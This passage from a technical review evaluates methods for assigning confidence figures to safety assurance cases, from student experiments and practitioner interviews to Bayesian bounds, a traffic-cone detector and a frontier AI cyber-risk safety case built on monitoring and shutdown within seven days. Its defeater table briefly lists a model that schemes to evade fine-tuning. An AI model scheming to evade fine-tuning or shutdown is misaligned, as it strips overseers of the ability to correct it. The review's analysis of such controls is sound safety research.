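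There are also few top claims to learn from. A company with twenty safety cases, each at 95% confidence, should expect one false top claim. If each claim had only an 85% chance of being true, the company should expect three false ones, but would still have an 18% chance of seeing at most one. This assumes that every false claim is discovered, which the shutdown system shows is far too optimistic.

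Good calibration on small claims may not carry over to the top claim, which also depends on questions that no audit can settle, such as whether the list of hazards is complete. Checking calibration is still worthwhile, because if an audit shows that an engineer's 99% confident answers about labels are right only 90% of the time, nobody should accept the same engineer's 99% for a hazard analysis.

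### An experiment with 31 students

Graydon and Holloway knew of only two empirical assessments of any of these methods. One was an experiment by Cyra and Górski with 31 master's students in information technology, who had attended a two-hour lecture on this kind of argument. The students formed three groups, each working on one type of argument step. Each student received five simple arguments with the supporting statements already rated, and then rated the conclusion of each.

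Cyra and Górski measured how much a student's first and repeated judgements of the same conclusion differed, and how much a student's judgement differed from the method's result. The differences below are root-mean-square averages, which give more weight to large differences. They are measured in categories of the rating scale, so 1 is the distance from "high confidence" to "very high confidence".

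| Comparison | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| A student's first and repeated judgements | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| A student's judgement and the method's result | 0.66 | 1.10 |

The method's results differed from the students' judgements by 1.10, about as much as the students' repeated judgements differed from their first ones (1.03). A very good method should do better, although Graydon and Holloway call this result encouraging. The difference between two judgements contains the random error of both, while the difference between a judgement and a perfect prediction contains the error of only one. If the errors are independent, a repeat difference of 1.03 implies an error of 1.03 / √2 = 0.73 in a single judgement. The method's difference of 1.10 is well above that, so random error can't explain all of it. The rest could come from differences between students or from a fault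 in the formula.

A difference of one category can change the result substantially. If a claim needs two statements and the warrant is certain, two ratings of "very high confidence" (0.8 before scaling) give 0.64, while two of "high confidence" (0.6) give 0.36.

Cyra and Górski also chose the scaling functions to fit the students' judgements, then measured how well the method matched those same judgements. Functions chosen this way can fit the quirks of these students and arguments, so the match will probably be worse for other people and arguments. A common remedy is to tune the method on four of the five arguments, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each argument has been used for testing. Graydon and Holloway found no sign that Cyra and Górski had done anything like this.

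Even a close match with new students would show only that the method reproduces students' judgments. Experienced assessors might judge differently, and everyone might be wrong. Cyra and Górski had justified their method by arguing that people are bad at complex inference from uncertain sources. They could reply that people judge single steps well and go wrong only over long chains, which the software calculates for them. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only single steps.

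### A survey of 21 experts

The other assessment was a survey by Nair and colleagues, who showed a presentation about their method to 21 safety experts they had chosen personally or found through LinkedIn. They then asked the experts whether using the method would lead to more accurate assessments of safety evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

A survey like this is useful before building a tool because it can show whether experts find a method understandable and might be willing to try it, but it can't show that the method is accurate. Graydon and Holloway note that people in surveys sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, and that Nair and colleagues described no precautions against this. The experts also had no data on the method's accuracy, so some may have been judging how sensible the presentation sounded.

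### What do practitioners do instead?

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, out of 29 they had invited through their professional networks. The interviewees averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, most often on cars, and 13 were in North America. Two researchers labelled the transcripts separately and then discussed their differences, which raised their agreement on the detailed labels from 57% to 97%. This shows that they could reach a consensus, but also that many of the labels were a matter of interpretation.

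| Way of gaining confidence | Participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Raising and answering defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Examining each argument step in turn | 5 |
| A quantitative method on a real system | 2 |

Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, one had a positive opinion, and the rest had no opinion or gave an unclear answer. Some doubted that the methods work at all, and one said "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others thought a case contains too much nuance to reduce to a few figures. One participant imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident the system would not hurt anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. Another believed engineers understand their own processes well but can't reliably turn that understanding into numbers.

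Nair and colleagues found 13 of 21 experts in favour of a method, while this study found 13 of 19 against quantitative methods. Differences between the studies help explain the opposing results. Nair and colleagues had just presented one method to people they had partly picked themselves, while the interviews asked about quantitative methods in general. Both results are also limited by being opinions. Eleven of the 13 critics knew about quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system. Of the two interviewees who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners don't trust these methods, but they give little reason to think the methods are wrong.

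The one positive participant used a Bayesian method and found that experts give more useful answers when they can react to an arbitrary starting figure. Reacting to a figure is probably easier than producing one from nothing, but the experts' answers may be biased towards it. A team could check for this bias by giving two groups of experts different starting figures and comparing their answers.

The participants objected to using numbers, not to assessing confidence. Seventeen said that confidence assessment had helped their past projects, and sixteen thought it should be mandatory or recommended. Fourteen used the results to communicate with managers, customers and other stakeholders, but only six used them to support a decision to deploy the system. When asked what stops people from assessing confidence by any method, thirteen cited the extra work, twelve the lack of guidance, and ten the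 difficulty of interpreting a quantitative result. Nine worried that different people would reach different answers.

Defeaters seem popular partly because looking for them reveals problems that people can fix. One participant's organisation had already written safety cases for several releases of a product when it looked for reasons to doubt them. It found about 25 previously unknown problems, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. A confidence figure would not have identified those problems. But nobody has shown that defeaters or reviews lead to accurate confidence either. Participants complained that they didn't know when to stop looking for defeaters, and one thought that the industry relies too much on peer review.

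The researchers drew their small sample from their own contacts. Diemert had already published on defeaters, so his contacts may use them more than most engineers do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* nevertheless takes the study as a sign of significant doubt about absolute probabilities. It adopts Assurance 2.0 anyway, in the hope that the figures will at least support comparisons.

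### Words in place of numbers

Diemert's doctoral thesis at the University of Victoria, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), develops the Certus language partly in response to these interviews. An assessor enters a phrase such as "very high" instead of a number, and the software represents it as a fuzzy set, in which a value can belong to a category to some degree. This avoids asking people for precision they don't have. It also discourages readers from trusting 0.826374 more than 0.8 only because it has more digits.

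Words can mean different things to different assessors, as "fair chance" did to officials before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Certus reduces this problem by giving each phrase a mathematical definition, but two assessors will agree only if they both know the definition and apply it the same way. Finding out whether they do would require a test with real assessors.

Diemert argues that confidence is a matter of judgement, so there may be no single right answer to compare a result with. He therefore looks for properties that would make a method trustworthy, rather than trying to show that its results are correct. For example, the results should respond predictably to changes in the inputs and fit the user's intuition. He evaluates Certus through a series of analyses and a case study.

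These are sensible requirements, but a method could meet them all and still be badly overconfident. Diemert is right that two reasonable people can have different confidence in the same claim. But the claim is still true or false, so over many claims we could find out whose confidence was better calibrated. This is difficult in practice because too few outcomes are known.

### Three tests that would settle more

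Graydon and Holloway proposed three tests for any method that produces a confidence figure:

- **Repeatability.** Several representative assessors apply the method to the same argument. If their results differ widely, the method is not measuring confidence.
- **Stability across equivalent arguments.** Different acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar results.
- **Prediction.** Researchers compare past confidence figures with accidents and incidents. Systems with higher figures should have fewer of them.

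Cyra and Górski's experiment covered part of the first test by measuring whether the same student gave the same answer twice. It did not measure whether different assessors would agree when applying the whole method to a realistic argument. Diemert's thesis, published ten years after Graydon and Holloway's report, repeats their point that no one has empirically validated the trustworthiness of any published method. Diemert, Shortt and Weber also list controlled experiments among the work researchers still need to do.

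Repeatability would take the least effort to test. A dozen engineers could assess the same argument in a few days, and the researchers could record their inputs separately from their choice of rules. This would show whether the engineers disagree about the evidence or about how to combine it. The difference matters because the rules of Assurance 2.0 can turn the same three inputs into anything from 55% to 99.7%. Repeatability would not be enough on its own, since a method that gives every argument a rating of "medium" is perfectly repeatable.

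Whether confidence figures predict accidents is the most important thing to test and by far the hardest. Suppose 1% of systems with high figures have a serious accident during their service, compared with 3% of those with low figures. Researchers would need about 760 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Safety cases are mostly confidential, and companies tend to repair or cancel a system with a low figure, so the low-figure group would be hard to fill.

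Researchers could make the test more practical by counting lesser events, such as serious defects found after release. If these affected 10% of the high-confidence systems and 30% of the others, about 60 systems in each group would be enough. A company with many products could start collecting this data now by recording the confidence figure for each release and later noting which claims turned out false.

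## Can a confidence figure serve as a graded score in a release decision?

Whoever decides on a release needs a rule for turning a confidence figure into an action. The most direct approach is to treat the figure as a score, as Yamamoto (2015) does by putting a rating scale inside the argument.

### Averaging grades up an argument

Yamamoto's method grades each item of evidence in a GSN diagram as −2 (strongly unsatisfied), −1 (unsatisfied), 0 (unknown), 1 (satisfied) or 2 (strongly satisfied). A claim with one item of evidence gets that item's grade, and a claim with several subclaims gets the weighted average of their grades.

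Graydon and Holloway reproduce Yamamoto's example, a system for managing devices on a local network. The top claim is that the system is safe and secure, with two thirds of the weight on safety. Multiplying the weights down through the diagram gives each subclaim's share of the top claim:

| Subclaim | Grade | Share of the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| The manager component is safe | 2 | 2/9 |
| The monitor component is safe | 2 | 2/9 |
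| The devices are safe | 2 | 2/9 |
| The system monitors abnormal events | 2 | 2/15 |
| The system controls access to devices | 2 | 2/15 |
| The system can encrypt communication | −2 | 1/15 |

The average is 1.73, which rounds to "strongly satisfied", although the system sends everything in plain text. The lowest grade is −2. (The diagram prints 1.4 for the top claim, which rounds only to "satisfied", but its own weights give 1.73.)

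As with PCMM levels, the steps between these grades need not be equal. An invented example shows how much a comparison of two designs depends on the size of those steps. Design A has two strongly satisfied claims and one unsatisfied claim, design B has three satisfied claims, and all claims have equal weight. In the table, the numbers assigned to the grades vary, but the order of the grades stays the same.

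| Numbers behind the words | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto's, from −2 to 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Strongly satisfied" becomes 3 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| "Unsatisfied" becomes −3 and "strongly unsatisfied" −4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The designs tie, then A scores higher, then B does, although the evidence stays the same. The lowest grade is "unsatisfied" for A and "satisfied" for B in every row, so ranking the designs by it gives the same result each time.

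The scale also can't distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, because one strongly satisfied claim and one strongly unsatisfied claim average to "unknown". Dempster-Shafer methods can make this distinction.

Using the lowest grade as the overall score ignores how many claims are weak and how much each one matters, so the network system would score −2 even on an isolated network where nobody needed encryption. Setting a required grade for each claim, as in the "Needed" column of the PCMM, would handle this better. The team could require a 2 for encryption on a public network and accept a −2 on an isolated one.

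Yamamoto proposed the method as a way to compare architectures early in development, when a rough average may do little harm. The method has no rule for deciding whether an architecture or a finished system is acceptable.

### Asking for less evidence where the risk is lower

Safety standards already use grades in another way, to set how much evidence a developer has to produce. This is graduated assurance. DO-178C assigns aircraft software to one of five levels according to the worst effect that a failure could have:

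| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

IEC 61508, for programmable electronic systems, has four Safety Integrity Levels, and ISO 26262, for cars, has four automotive versions of them.

The number of objectives is a poor guide to how much confidence a developer gives up by working to a lower level. Only two objectives separate level A from level B, but one of them requires MC/DC, a demanding form of test coverage in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people often weigh cost against confidence informally, if they state the trade-off at all.

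Bloomfield and Rushby propose calculating confidence with and without an item of evidence to see how far it would fall if the item were dropped. They stress that the absolute values mean little and that the purpose is to compare arguments.

Suppose the manufacturer of the pedestrian detector also wants to use it in a cheaper product that only warns the driver. The full evidence is the track tests, the simulation tests and an audit that raises confidence in the labels from 90% to 99%. The table shows confidence in the claim after dropping one item, using the Assurance 2.0 rule for independent support and the Bayesian network from earlier.

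| Evidence | Assurance 2.0 | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Without the simulation tests | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| Without the label audit | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| Without the track tests | 89.1% | 89.4% |

The two methods' figures for the detector without the audit differ by almost three percentage points, but both methods rank the options in the same order. On either ranking, the simulation would be the first item to drop, unless one of the others costs far more. The shared ranking supports using the figures for comparisons, although it arises partly because both methods treat the tests as independent once the labels are sound.

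Lowering the level of a whole argument is harder, because someone has to rewrite the steps that relied on the missing evidence. At level D of DO-178C, one large step from the code to the high-level requirements replaces two smaller ones, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect the large step's sideclaim to be harder to justify.

Suppose assessors have 97% confidence in the sideclaim of each of the two small steps. Together, these limit confidence to 0.97² = 94.1%. If the assessors give the sideclaim of the large step 95%, the level D argument will score higher, although it has less evidence. The fuller argument will score higher only if they already believe that the large step deserves less than 94.1%. The result therefore mostly repeats a judgement that the calculation was supposed to inform.

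In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby hoped to examine an example of graduated assurance by Daw, Beecher and Holloway. A real example would be a much better test than the detector, because the assessors would have to justify every rewritten step.

### How much does the remaining doubt matter?

Comparing arguments shows which one is stronger, but not whether either is strong enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat how good a system has to be and how much to trust it as separate questions. A calculation in Bloomfield (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, connects the two. He calls it a "chain of confidence". It generalises the earlier calculation for a shutdown system, which assumed that the system always fails if the claim is false:

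expected failure probability = confidence × target + doubt × worst case

The target is the failure probability in the claim. The worst case is the highest failure probability the system could have if the claim is false. Take a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, 95% confidence, and a worst case of 1 in 100, which is 100 in 10,000. The expected number of failures in 10,000 demands is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 0.95 + 5 = 5.95

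Doubt accounts for 84% of this result. Claiming a target ten times stricter with the same confidence would only lower the result to 5.1. The developers would therefore do better to reduce the doubt or find evidence for a lower worst case.

Rearranging the formula gives the confidence that a decision requires:

required confidence = (worst case − tolerable) / (worst case − target)

If the decision maker can tolerate 2 failures in 10,000 demands, the required confidence is (100 − 2) / (100 − 1), or about 99%. It changes greatly with the worst case:

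| Worst case if the claim is false | Confidence required |
|---|---|
| Fails once in 1,000 demands | 88.9% |
| Fails once in 100 demands | 99.0% |
| Fails on every demand | 99.99% |

A company that required 95% confidence for all its products would be too strict with the first system and much too lenient with the last. A confidence figure can therefore support a release decision only together with the target and the worst case.

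The formula's weakness is that it assumes the system cannot be worse than the stated worst case. Even a 0.1% chance that the system fails on every demand would add about 10 expected failures per 10,000 demands, more than all other sources combined. The developers need a separate reason to believe the worst case, such as a simple backup that works even when the main system doesn't.

### What does failure-free operation add?

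Once a system is in use, its operating record becomes further evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, without other information, *n* failure-free hours give only about a 50% chance of another *n* failure-free hours. Conservative Bayesian Inference improves on this by combining the record with confidence from the assurance case.

The method starts with confidence *c* that the system has no critical faults, in which case it never fails critically. If it does have such faults, nobody knows its failure probability per hour, *q*, so the method assumes whichever value gives the worst prediction. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance of another *m* hours without a critical failure as at least the smallest value, over all *q*, of

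[c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The worst value of *q* lies in the middle. A very unreliable system would probably have failed already, and a system that almost never fails will probably keep working. This table shows the guaranteed chance for three starting levels of confidence:

| Confidence in no critical faults | Next *n* hours | Next 10*n* hours | Next 100*n* hours |
|---|---|---|---|
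| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |

The figures for 100*n* hours are barely above the starting confidence, so a short record helps with near-term predictions but adds almost nothing to long-range ones. This suits a gradual release, in which the growing record supports longer predictions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough at first, because the initial assurance has to cover only a few aircraft over a few months. If each round of operation is then ten times as long as the record so far, five rounds take the total from 10,000 hours to more than a billion.

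The first round is still risky because, with 95% confidence, the guarantee allows up to a 3.6% chance of a critical failure in the first 100,000 hours, which is a lot for a passenger aircraft. Starting with 99% confidence reduces this limit to 0.7%. The true risk may be much lower because the method uses worst-case assumptions, but confidence in the safety of the early flights depends heavily on the assurance case.

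The figure *c* also has to be confidence that the system has no critical faults. Confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands can't replace *c*, because a system that meets that limit may still have critical faults. The formula assumes that the software and its operating conditions stay the same, so a major update may make much of the record irrelevant.

### Who sets the threshold, and who sets the inputs?

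Most of the proposed methods don't include a decision rule like Bloomfield's. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods and found that the papers on eight of them suggest using confidence to decide whether a system is safe or secure enough to deploy. Hobbs and Lloyd, Nair and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues all suggest this, but none of them specifies how much confidence is enough.

Nair and colleagues have a rule for turning their result into a single grade, but it works badly. In their hazard log example, 0.733 of the belief is on "high" or "very high" and only 0.099 on "medium". The usual median of this distribution is "high", but they report "medium" as the median. Graydon and Holloway point out that this procedure would give "medium" for every hazard log, whatever the evidence.

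Another problem with a threshold is that people can change the inputs to reach it. Hobbs and Lloyd expect the first result to be lower than the analyst would like, and suggest a sensitivity analysis to find the cheapest way to raise it. This is good advice if the analyst then collects better evidence, but the same analysis also shows which estimate to change to reach the threshold without it.

Suppose the detector needs 90% confidence and has 89.6%. Raising confidence in the labels from 90% to 90.5% gives

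0.995 × 0.905 = 90.05%

A difference of half a percentage point in one judgement is enough for release, but no expert can reliably tell 90% from 90.5%. If the manufacturer proposed 92% for the labels and the regulator 88%, they might settle on 90% without learning anything about the data.

Bloomfield warns against this kind of positional bargaining, in which each side defends a figure and trades concessions, and against reducing a decision to one dimension. He would use numbers to explore trade-offs and a written judgement to support the decision. The evaluator judges the system adequately safe or unsafe, or finds the case insufficient to decide, and gives reasons, including which doubts they explored and what evidence could have proved their verdict wrong. Making a small change to an input is then less useful for bargaining, because a new figure for the labels would need a new reason. However,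 this approach also leaves more to the evaluator, and two evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same case.

### Grading the knowledge behind the number

Equal figures can also rest on very different knowledge. One engineer's 90% confidence in the labels might come from an audit and another's from the supplier's reputation. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object that readers can't tell from a number how someone chose it, and that this information is lost as the number passes up through the argument.

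They propose calling a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise calling it uncertain. Strong knowledge has to meet four criteria:

- **Direction.** There is enough representative evidence, it consistently points one way, and the assessors have looked for evidence against it.
- **Interpretation.** The meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial, and the assessors have looked for hidden assumptions.
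- **Source.** The assessors trust whoever produced the evidence, or a trusted party without a conflict of interest has verified it.
- **Method.** The developers used recognised methods correctly, or qualified independent experts have approved any new ones.

If the assessors' knowledge about a claim is weak, they may still treat it as an assumption if someone can enforce it, or can detect a breach and respond in time. They may also make the whole case conditional on someone else ensuring that the claim holds.

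The results then pass up the argument by logic instead of arithmetic. If the justification for a step is false or uncertain, the parent claim is uncertain, however good the subclaims are. Hafver and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in images. The tool matches human experts on a set of test images, and the knowledge behind that claim is strong. But nobody knows whether the experts would find more cracks by inspecting the structure up close than by looking at images, so the claim that the tool is as good as a close-up inspection remains uncertain.

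This gives a simple decision rule, since Hafver and colleagues would not accept an argument while any uncertainty remains. It also makes small adjustments pointless, because moving from 90% to 90.5% doesn't change the category. But the result is not a graded score, because a case with one uncertain claim gets the same result as a case with fifty. A developer therefore can't use it to see how much confidence they would lose by dropping a test for a low-risk product. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

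They mention a numerical version that gives the parent claim a 50% chance of being true when the justification fails. For the detector, this would be

0.995 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 94.6%

They advise against using it because the figure would look more precise than the knowledge behind it.

Defenders of numbers can reply that people misread words too, as officials did with "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion. "Strong knowledge" is harder to misread because it has written criteria, but assessors still have to interpret them. One assessor might consider an audit of 200 images large enough, while another wants 20,000. They can at least settle this by discussing how many labelling errors each audit would probably find, which is more useful than arguing over a percentage.

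A team can also qualify a confidence figure in words. The detector team could report 90% confidence in its labels and add that the knowledge behind this figure is weak because nobody has audited the labels. A manager who sees 89.6% against a threshold of 90% would then know to ask for an audit instead of a new estimate.

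## What happens when the methods are applied to machine learning and frontier AI?

A learned component, such as the pedestrian detector, gets its behaviour from training on examples, not from instructions engineers wrote. Its developers therefore lack some of the evidence that assurance arguments usually rely on.

Machine-learning components have no detailed specification. Reviewers of ordinary aircraft software can compare the code with its low-level requirements, but nobody can write such requirements for recognising a pedestrian in an image. Reviewers therefore have nothing to compare a pedestrian detector's learned parameters with, and developers have to rely much more on tests.

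Test results carry over only to conditions that resemble the tests. Suppose a detector finds 96% of pedestrians in its test images, nearly all taken at midday, but only 70% when the sun is low. If a fifth of its driving is in low sun, it will find

0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 70% = 90.8%

More midday images would only make the 96% more precise. The match can also get worse after release. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) warn that changes in the data, the surroundings or the rest of the system can invalidate an argument.

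Different tests of a learned component also tend to share weaknesses. Herd and colleagues note that the usual assumption of independent evidence often fails because several measurements use the same dataset or model. In the pedestrian detector example, the labels for the track and simulation tests are not independent. A backup detector may also miss the same pedestrians as the main one if both were trained on the same images.

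### A figure for a traffic-cone detector

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use subjective logic to calculate confidence for a learned detector of traffic cones, part of a driving function that recognises motorway roadworks. Their argument is that the detector is safe because the developers have reduced the weaknesses in the model and in its data. They give figures for one claim, about the model's performance. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. Counting hits as favourable evidence and misses as unfavourable gives

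belief = 2334 / 2442 = 0.9558

disbelief = 106 / 2442 = 0.0434

uncertainty = 2 / 2442 = 0.0008

They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the counts don't show how good the dataset is.

The belief of 0.9558 is almost the same as the detector's success rate, which makes it a poor measure of confidence in a claim. It estimates how likely the detector is to find the next cone. Someone assessing the claim wants to know how likely the detector is to meet its requirement, which depends on what the requirement is. The last column below gives that probability for three invented requirements, using the same counts and no other prior knowledge:

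| Required success rate | Belief from the counts | Probability that the detector meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.956 | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 0.956 | About 93% |
| 97% | 0.956 | Under 0.1% |

The more original part of the method updates the figure while the detector runs. In a driving simulator, a monitor checks each frame and records a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. After every ten frames, the method adds the new evidence to the old and applies a penalty for any violations. One violation in ten frames gives a disbelief of 1/12, or 0.083. If the penalty moves that share of the claim's belief into disbelief, belief falls from 0.956 to 0.876. Without the penalty, the ten frames would barely change belief.

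Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this because a violation calls for a quick response, while a clean stretch of road is only weak evidence. In one simulated scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden, and belief dropped, then recovered slowly. A short night-time run left more of the belief uncertain because it produced few frames. This behaviour is useful in an alarm, but it means the result is no longer an ordinary probability.

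The monitor counts a frame with no cones in it as a success, which would inflate belief on a real road. Adding 10,000 frames of empty road to the original counts would raise belief from 0.956 to 0.991, even though the detector had found no new cones. Counting only frames that contain cones would fix this. The monitor also relies on the simulator for the position of every cone, which is a harder problem to solve. On a real road, it would need another source of correct answers, such as people who label recordings afterwards.

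These figures cover only one claim. Herd and colleagues apply subjective logic up to a top claim, but their argument is a generic one about two hazards and doesn't involve a learned component. They give each inference a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even when every item of evidence has complete belief, the top claim has a belief of only 0.86, because some belief is lost at each inference. With more realistic evidence, it has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. The 0.95 is an assumption for illustration. For a cone detector, the corresponding inference is from results on test images to safety at real roadworks, and testing on 2,440 cones doesn't establish how strong that inference is.

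### Arguing that a model cannot help cyber attackers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as the largest language models. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They started from a template by Goemans and colleagues for an inability argument, which concludes that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. If a model has that ability, developers would need a different argument, for example that their controls prevent the harm.

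The top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Its two subclaims are that the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Developers can test a model's skill at conventional attacks but not at attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on noticing new attacks after release.

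Barrett and colleagues expand this part of the argument. In their version, the developers will take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, and no such attack will cause more than $1 billion of damage in that time. They support the seven days with three subclaims:

- **Detection.** Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- **Revision.** The developers update the safety case within five days of detection.
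- **Removal.** They take the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

Each subclaim has its own evidence and its own sideclaim. The evidence for removal is a successful test of the emergency procedure, for example, and the sideclaim is that the test was representative of real conditions. All the inputs are hypothetical:

| Subclaim | Confidence from evidence | Confidence in sideclaim | Product |
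|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Removal | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The older Assurance 2.0 rules, which were current at the time, give

product: 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 21.8%

sum of doubts: 1 − (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30) = −0.30, which counts as 0

Another sideclaim, at 80%, is that the three activities follow each other without delay. Including it lowers the product to 17.4%.

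Barrett and colleagues suspect that such low figures come partly from treating the subclaims as independent, since the same people and budget may support all three activities. But even if the subclaims are dependent, the probability that all three are true can't exceed the 48% for detection.

The seven-day limit leaves more room for a better figure. If detection takes two days and revision only three, the model can still be offline in time, although the detection subclaim is false. Suppose that there is a 30% chance of meeting the limit when at least one of the premises fails. Total probability then gives

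0.174 + 0.826 × 0.30 = 42.2%

That is much higher than 17.4%, but nobody would release a dangerous system based on it. To reach 95% with the product rule, each of the seven inputs would have to be about 99.3%. One of them is a forecast of whether a company's executives would shut down a profitable product. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for every input.

Assurance 2.0 would not allow this calculation yet, because two defeaters remain open. The first is that some past attacks went unnoticed for many weeks, which casts doubt on whether attacks would be detected. The second is evidence that decision makers under commercial pressure might not follow the emergency procedure. Barrett and colleagues do the calculation anyway to see how the method works, and say that their expanded argument is not meant to be strong.

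Barrett and colleagues also found a problem with accepting some doubt about whether monitoring will notice every new attack. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to show that the risk from this residual concern is small, so they have to estimate how likely such an attack is and how much harm it could do. Better figures would not solve this problem, because developers rely on monitoring precisely for the attacks they can't predict. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, but they don't work this out.

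### Fifty copies of one language model

Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and the experts for a human panel, so they obtained the inputs by running the Delphi method with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, in place of the experts.

The panel has 50 instances of the model. Each plays one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or an analyst of regulatory policy, and gives a probability for the statement in question. The researchers used a high temperature setting, which makes a model's answers more varied. If the standard deviation of the answers is below ten percentage points, the procedure stops. Otherwise every instance receives the answers and gives a new probability, for up to five rounds. The result is a weighted average that gives more weight to instances whose answers changed little between rounds.

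This weighting favors an instance that repeats its first answer regardless of what it reads over one that changes its answer for a good reason, even though consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. Human elicitation methods such as Cooke's avoid this by basing the weights on how well people answer questions with known answers.

Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions were about events after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were already known. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus, even though the humans sometimes had over six months' more information. The result is encouraging, but the panel's probabilities were less extreme, so a score that also rewards informative forecasts would have been a stronger test.

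They then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to be sustained, and ran the whole procedure ten times:

| Defeater | Mean estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermines the evaluation | 73% | 4 |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
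| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators under pressure bias the tasks | 66% | 4 |
| Developers see little of how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 |
| The model schemes to evade fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

Barrett and colleagues rightly take the small standard deviations as a sign of consistency. But the first seven estimates lie within 11 percentage points of each other, although they concern very different things, from company incentives to the scoring of tests. The panel may have judged all seven about equally likely, or it may tend to answer "about 70%" whenever a worry sounds plausible. The standard deviations would be small in either case.

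### Does agreement show that the panel is right?

Averaging many estimates helps when their errors differ, because the errors partly cancel out. Errors that all the panellists share remain in the average. If every pair of panellists has the same correlation between their errors, a panel of *n* is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

independent panellists. For 50 instances, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent panellists |
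|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Barrett and colleagues don't measure this correlation. It could easily be high, since all 50 instances have the same training, and telling one to act as an economist doesn't give it any new information. Running the panel ten times doesn't help, because an error the model learned in training would affect all ten runs. The procedure also encourages agreement by showing the instances each other's answers and stopping once the answers are close enough.

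The Metaculus test gives some evidence that agreement is informative, because the instances tended to disagree more on questions that the panel got wrong. The p-value was 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, so the effect may be real but needs a larger test. The questions were also general forecasting questions, and the members of a panel that forecasts elections well could still make the same mistakes about whether companies follow their own shutdown procedures.

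A better test would use past computer security events with known outcomes, and compare this panel with human experts and with models from several developers. In particular, it should measure how often the instances were all wrong on questions where they agreed closely. For now, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with help from language models. Their panel's clearest advantage is that other people can rerun it and inspect the prompts. A regulator could reword a question and see how much the estimate changes, which is hard to do with busy human experts.

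### Which doubt should the team investigate first?

A developer may have dozens of defeaters and too few people to investigate them all at once. Barrett and colleagues would start with any that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that could force large changes to the system or the argument. They rank the rest by a score:

(probability of being sustained + impact) / effort

A team can also give each of the three terms a weight. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. In the cyber example, refuting the defeater about late detection raises the result from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the one about commercial pressure raises it to 0.20. With all weights set to 1, the scores are:

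| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks go unnoticed for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Pressure to keep the model online | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

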